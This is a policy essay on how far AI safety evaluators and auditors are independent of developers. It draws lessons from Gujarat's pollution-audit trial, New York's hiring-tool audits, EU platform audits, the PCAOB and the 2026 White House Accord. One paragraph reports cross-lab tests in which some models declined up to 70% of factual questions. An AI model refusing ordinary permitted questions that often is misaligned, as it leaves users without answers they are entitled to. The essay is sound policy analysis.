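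Sending the full report to a regulator doesn't help readers directly, since they would have to trust the regulator as well as the evaluator. It would help more if the regulator also had to publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the evaluator's conclusion. In the virology case, the statement could confirm, without revealing the prompts, that the evidence contradicts the developer's claim. The developer would then have less to gain from excessive redactions, because a regulator with the power to investigate would have seen what it removed.

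## Who should choose, pay and supervise the evaluators?

An evaluator that is free to publish still isn't independent if the developer chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A strict evaluator risks losing clients to a more lenient one. Even without a bribe, the evaluator may give the client the benefit of the doubt on every close call, such as whether to count ten refusals as wrong answers.

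A developer can also exploit honest evaluators by publishing only the result it prefers. Suppose the virology model would answer 67% of all such questions correctly, which is above the 65% safeguard line, and an auditor tests it on 200 new questions. Even an auditor who did the work properly would, by chance, measure a score below 65% about one time in four. A developer that hired three such auditors separately would have a 58% chance of getting at least one score below the line, and could publish only that report.

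### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on how to change these incentives comes from a two-year randomized trial of factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would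 have cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
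3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen.

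| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the limits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% did according to the rechecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on switching to better auditors.

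Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

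The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that most of the changes would have been weak alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency.

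Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. Software now chooses the auditor, so officials can't influence the choice either, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL says the trial cut air and water pollution by 28%, but in the original study the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

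### How far the trial applies to AI

Frontier developers usually choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. The trial there is a reason to be sceptical of reforms that keep this arrangement and add only a certificate or a limit on how long an auditor can serve, because Gujarat had both and its auditors still filed false reports.

AI evaluation differs greatly from pollution testing. The colleges could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and procedure, but two AI evaluators can honestly disagree about how much risk a score implies. Rechecks therefore suit facts, such as the marks on the 200 virology answers or the number of test runs. A bonus for accuracy would also work for those facts, but if it covered judgements about risk, evaluators would earn more by guessing what the checker thinks.

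Random rechecks are less of a deterrent in AI because there are few frontier developers. A Gujarat audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team with 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator with two clients would have only a 36% chance, so a supervisor would have to recheck most AI audits to deter evaluators as much. Random assignment also achieves less when only three or four organizations can do the job. Each needs time to learn a developer's systems, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields.

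The misconduct was also more blatant in Gujarat, where auditors apparently made up readings. METR has described milder pressure in its own work, affecting decisions about redactions and unflattering remarks. Assigning METR to a company might free it to push harder, but it probably wouldn't produce an 80% drop in false statements from an evaluator that already tries to be accurate.

Air or water became cleaner only when a regulator acted on bad reports. Similarly, if an assigned auditor found that the virology model scored 67%, the developer might still release it without safeguards unless a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board could stop the release.

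In the trial, anyone with the reports could have seen that readings clustered just under the legal limit, which was a warning sign. Outsiders could easily look for the same pattern in AI evaluations if developers published enough scores and thresholds. A single score of 62% against a threshold of 65% proves nothing, but dozens of scores just under their thresholds and hardly any just over would need an explanation. Someone would still have to rerun the tests, because there could be an innocent explanation, such as a company training its models to stay below the threshold.

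### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

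For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that carry enough weight in the hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves which tools do. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it off its website. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

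The audits that employers did publish were often weak. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 of them, by 11 known auditors. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores contained no information about the tool. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where the audits gave the number of these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, with all of them belonging to one group. That assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if these applicants resembled the others. Even so, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a client.

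Part of the problem is that the law, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, leaves auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. When the client also chooses the auditor, an auditor that asks for less access and evidence has an advantage.

Supervision was weak as well. In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department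 had not followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office, and it has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, so it benefits if they worry about enforcement, but the figures are the comptroller's.

These failures matter for the Illinois audits that start in 2028. The Illinois law at least defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power, which leaves developers much less room to exempt themselves. But a state official who receives only a redacted audit report will find it harder to spot a poor audit than New York's officials did with public audits.

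### Platform audits in the European Union

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that laws requiring audits of AI often leave the word "audit" vague, and gives the EU's Digital Services Act as one example. The Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, including how they assess risks from their recommendation systems.

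The Act has fairly specific rules on auditors' independence. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, so the main incentive behind the false reports in Gujarat remains. The European Commission's power to fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover may counteract that incentive, but it is hard to know because nobody seems to have compared these audits with independent rechecks.

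### How the PCAOB supervises financial auditors

The United States keeps a similar arrangement for company accounts but supervises the auditors much more closely. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Together, these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so having many other clients does not guarantee an auditor's independence.

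An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board sets auditing standards and inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits to review, read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, with more valuable companies paying more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

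Under the 2002 law, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors decides instead of the managers. The law also stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

Inspection has not eliminated bad audits. PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence for some part of the auditor's opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Audit firms can also find out in advance which audits will be inspected. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

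A similar body for AI could inspect the virology auditor's files, re-mark 50 of the answers and check whether the auditor had seen the complete logs. It would need staff who could do this and a legal right to the unredacted evidence.

### The White House Accord

No such body supervises AI auditors in the United States, although the leading developers have promised to hire some. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, released on September 29, 2026. (Some early reports listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in place of SpaceX.) According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

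The companies and the administration agreed on deadlines at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

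The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* makes clear that the January standards concern the companies' own controls, such as those meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and not the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow job on December 30, and it would face no penalty under the Accord if it hired nobody.

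Auditing firms have asked for stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an auditor reviews controls it helped design. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business with the developer before they start and have the quality of their work independently reviewed. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the auditing firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. In Gujarat, a plant could buy an audit for less than it cost to do one properly, which supports that argument.

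Both firms would probably gain from such rules, because accreditation modelled on their existing business could bring them clients while excluding non-profits and university groups that have more experience with frontier models. Desai concedes that neither conventional auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and warns against rules that small developers couldn't afford to follow. The questions about qualifications and conflicts of interest are sound regardless of who asks them, but auditing firms shouldn't be the only ones to answer them.

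### Conflicts of interest among evaluators

Non-profit evaluators can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant free access to the companies' models, for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could make METR's other work harder by withdrawing this access. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove.

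Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. A good disclosure rule would cover positions a relative is discussing as well as those they already hold. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

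Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Strong beliefs about catastrophe might make an evaluator too quick to see danger, while friendship with developers might make it too lenient. Publishing the evidence behind an evaluation helps with both problems.

Non-profits also may not want the job. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A developer that counted METR's current work as its audit under the Accord would need to show that METR had agreed to that role.

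Commercial firms have more staff and more experience with formal audits, but the company they examine is usually also their customer. Anthropic has hired Accenture, a large consulting company, for embedded evaluation. To judge that work, readers would need to know what Anthropic pays for it and how much other business the two companies do together. A consultancy that helps its clients adopt a developer's models has a further reason not to criticize those models.

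Government bodies don't need to win developers as clients, and they can receive secrets that a company wouldn't show a competitor, but they have political conflicts of interest. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But an administration that wants American companies to lead in AI might prefer a mild report, or a harsh one about a company that had criticized it. A formal reporting line, fixed terms for the centre's director and a duty to publish results would make political interference easier to detect.

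Rival developers have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the findings. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company could describe that result as a strength, so readers needed both the refusal rates and the error rates. The tests gave a useful second opinion on how the models behaved, but they weren't an audit, because neither company opened its internal records to the other.

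Musk has suggested that developers in the United States and China review each other's models, though Curi notes that some people think competition makes this unlikely. Reciprocal reviews also give companies a reason to be lenient with each other, since a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return.

| Evaluator | Main pressure on it | What it does well | Useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
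| Non-profit | Need for access; personal ties; donors' views | Technical tests of frontier models | Guaranteed access; public list of ties and donors |
| Commercial firm | Fees and other business from the developer | Large, documented reviews | Assignment by someone else; ban on other services |
| Government body | Political influence | Handling secrets; compelling evidence where the law allows | Formal independence; duty to publish |
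| Rival developer | Wish to harm a competitor or avoid retaliation | Finding technical faults in released models | Tests that others can rerun |

### Reforms and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest reform. A developer could publish each auditor's name when it hires them, along with the fee, the scope of the audit and any other business between them. A company that hired three auditors and published one report would then have to explain why there was nothing from the other two. Auditors would still be under pressure to please the client, but readers could take that pressure into account.

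Assignment by a third party would weaken that pressure directly. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and choose one at random for a term of perhaps three years, long enough to learn the developer's systems. The developer could object to a specific conflict, such as recent work for a rival, but not to a reputation for strictness. Random choice would match evaluators to developers less well, since the best evaluator for biological risks might get a company whose main problem is cybersecurity. Assigning a separate evaluator for each subject would reduce this problem but would give more people access to secrets. Political influence could also return if officials chose by hand, which is a good reason to assign evaluators by software, as in Gujarat.

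Assigning auditors works best when developers pay into a shared fund, because a company that pays its assigned auditor directly can still delay payment or offer extra work. Suppose six developers each needed a $1 million audit, roughly the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second assurance level. If a separate team rechecked every audit at half that cost, the total would be $9 million, or $1.5 million per developer. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Setting the fee is harder. Auditors will skip work if the fee is too low, as they apparently did in Gujarat, but they can also skip work and keep the money they save if the fee is generous and nobody rechecks the audits.

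Accreditation would keep out firms that lack technical skill or adequate security. It can also tie a young field to methods that soon become outdated, and the expense may deter small evaluators. An accreditor could reduce both problems by testing whether applicants can find errors planted in a sample evaluation, instead of asking how many years they have been in business.

Cooling-off periods address the concern that evaluators may be hoping for a job at the company they are assessing. A one-year ban on moving between developers and evaluators would do little harm in a profession with thousands of qualified people, but in AI safety it could exclude some of the few who understand how a particular developer works. A narrower rule would let a former Anthropic employee join METR immediately but keep them off assessments of Anthropic for a year. Moves from an evaluator to a developer need a stricter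 rule, because an evaluator who plans to join the developer might soften a report before leaving.

Legal liability would give auditors a reason to be careful even when the client wants a quick approval. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor over a negligent or dishonest opinion. If customers could sue AI auditors in the same way, a firm that approved the virology claim without looking at the logs might have to pay for the resulting harm. But the threat of ruinous damages would encourage auditors to write narrow, heavily qualified conclusions, and a single lawsuit might bankrupt a small non-profit. Capping damages and requiring insurance would help. The law would also have to protect auditors from lawsuits by the developers they criticize, or approving a model would be safer for them than reporting a problem.
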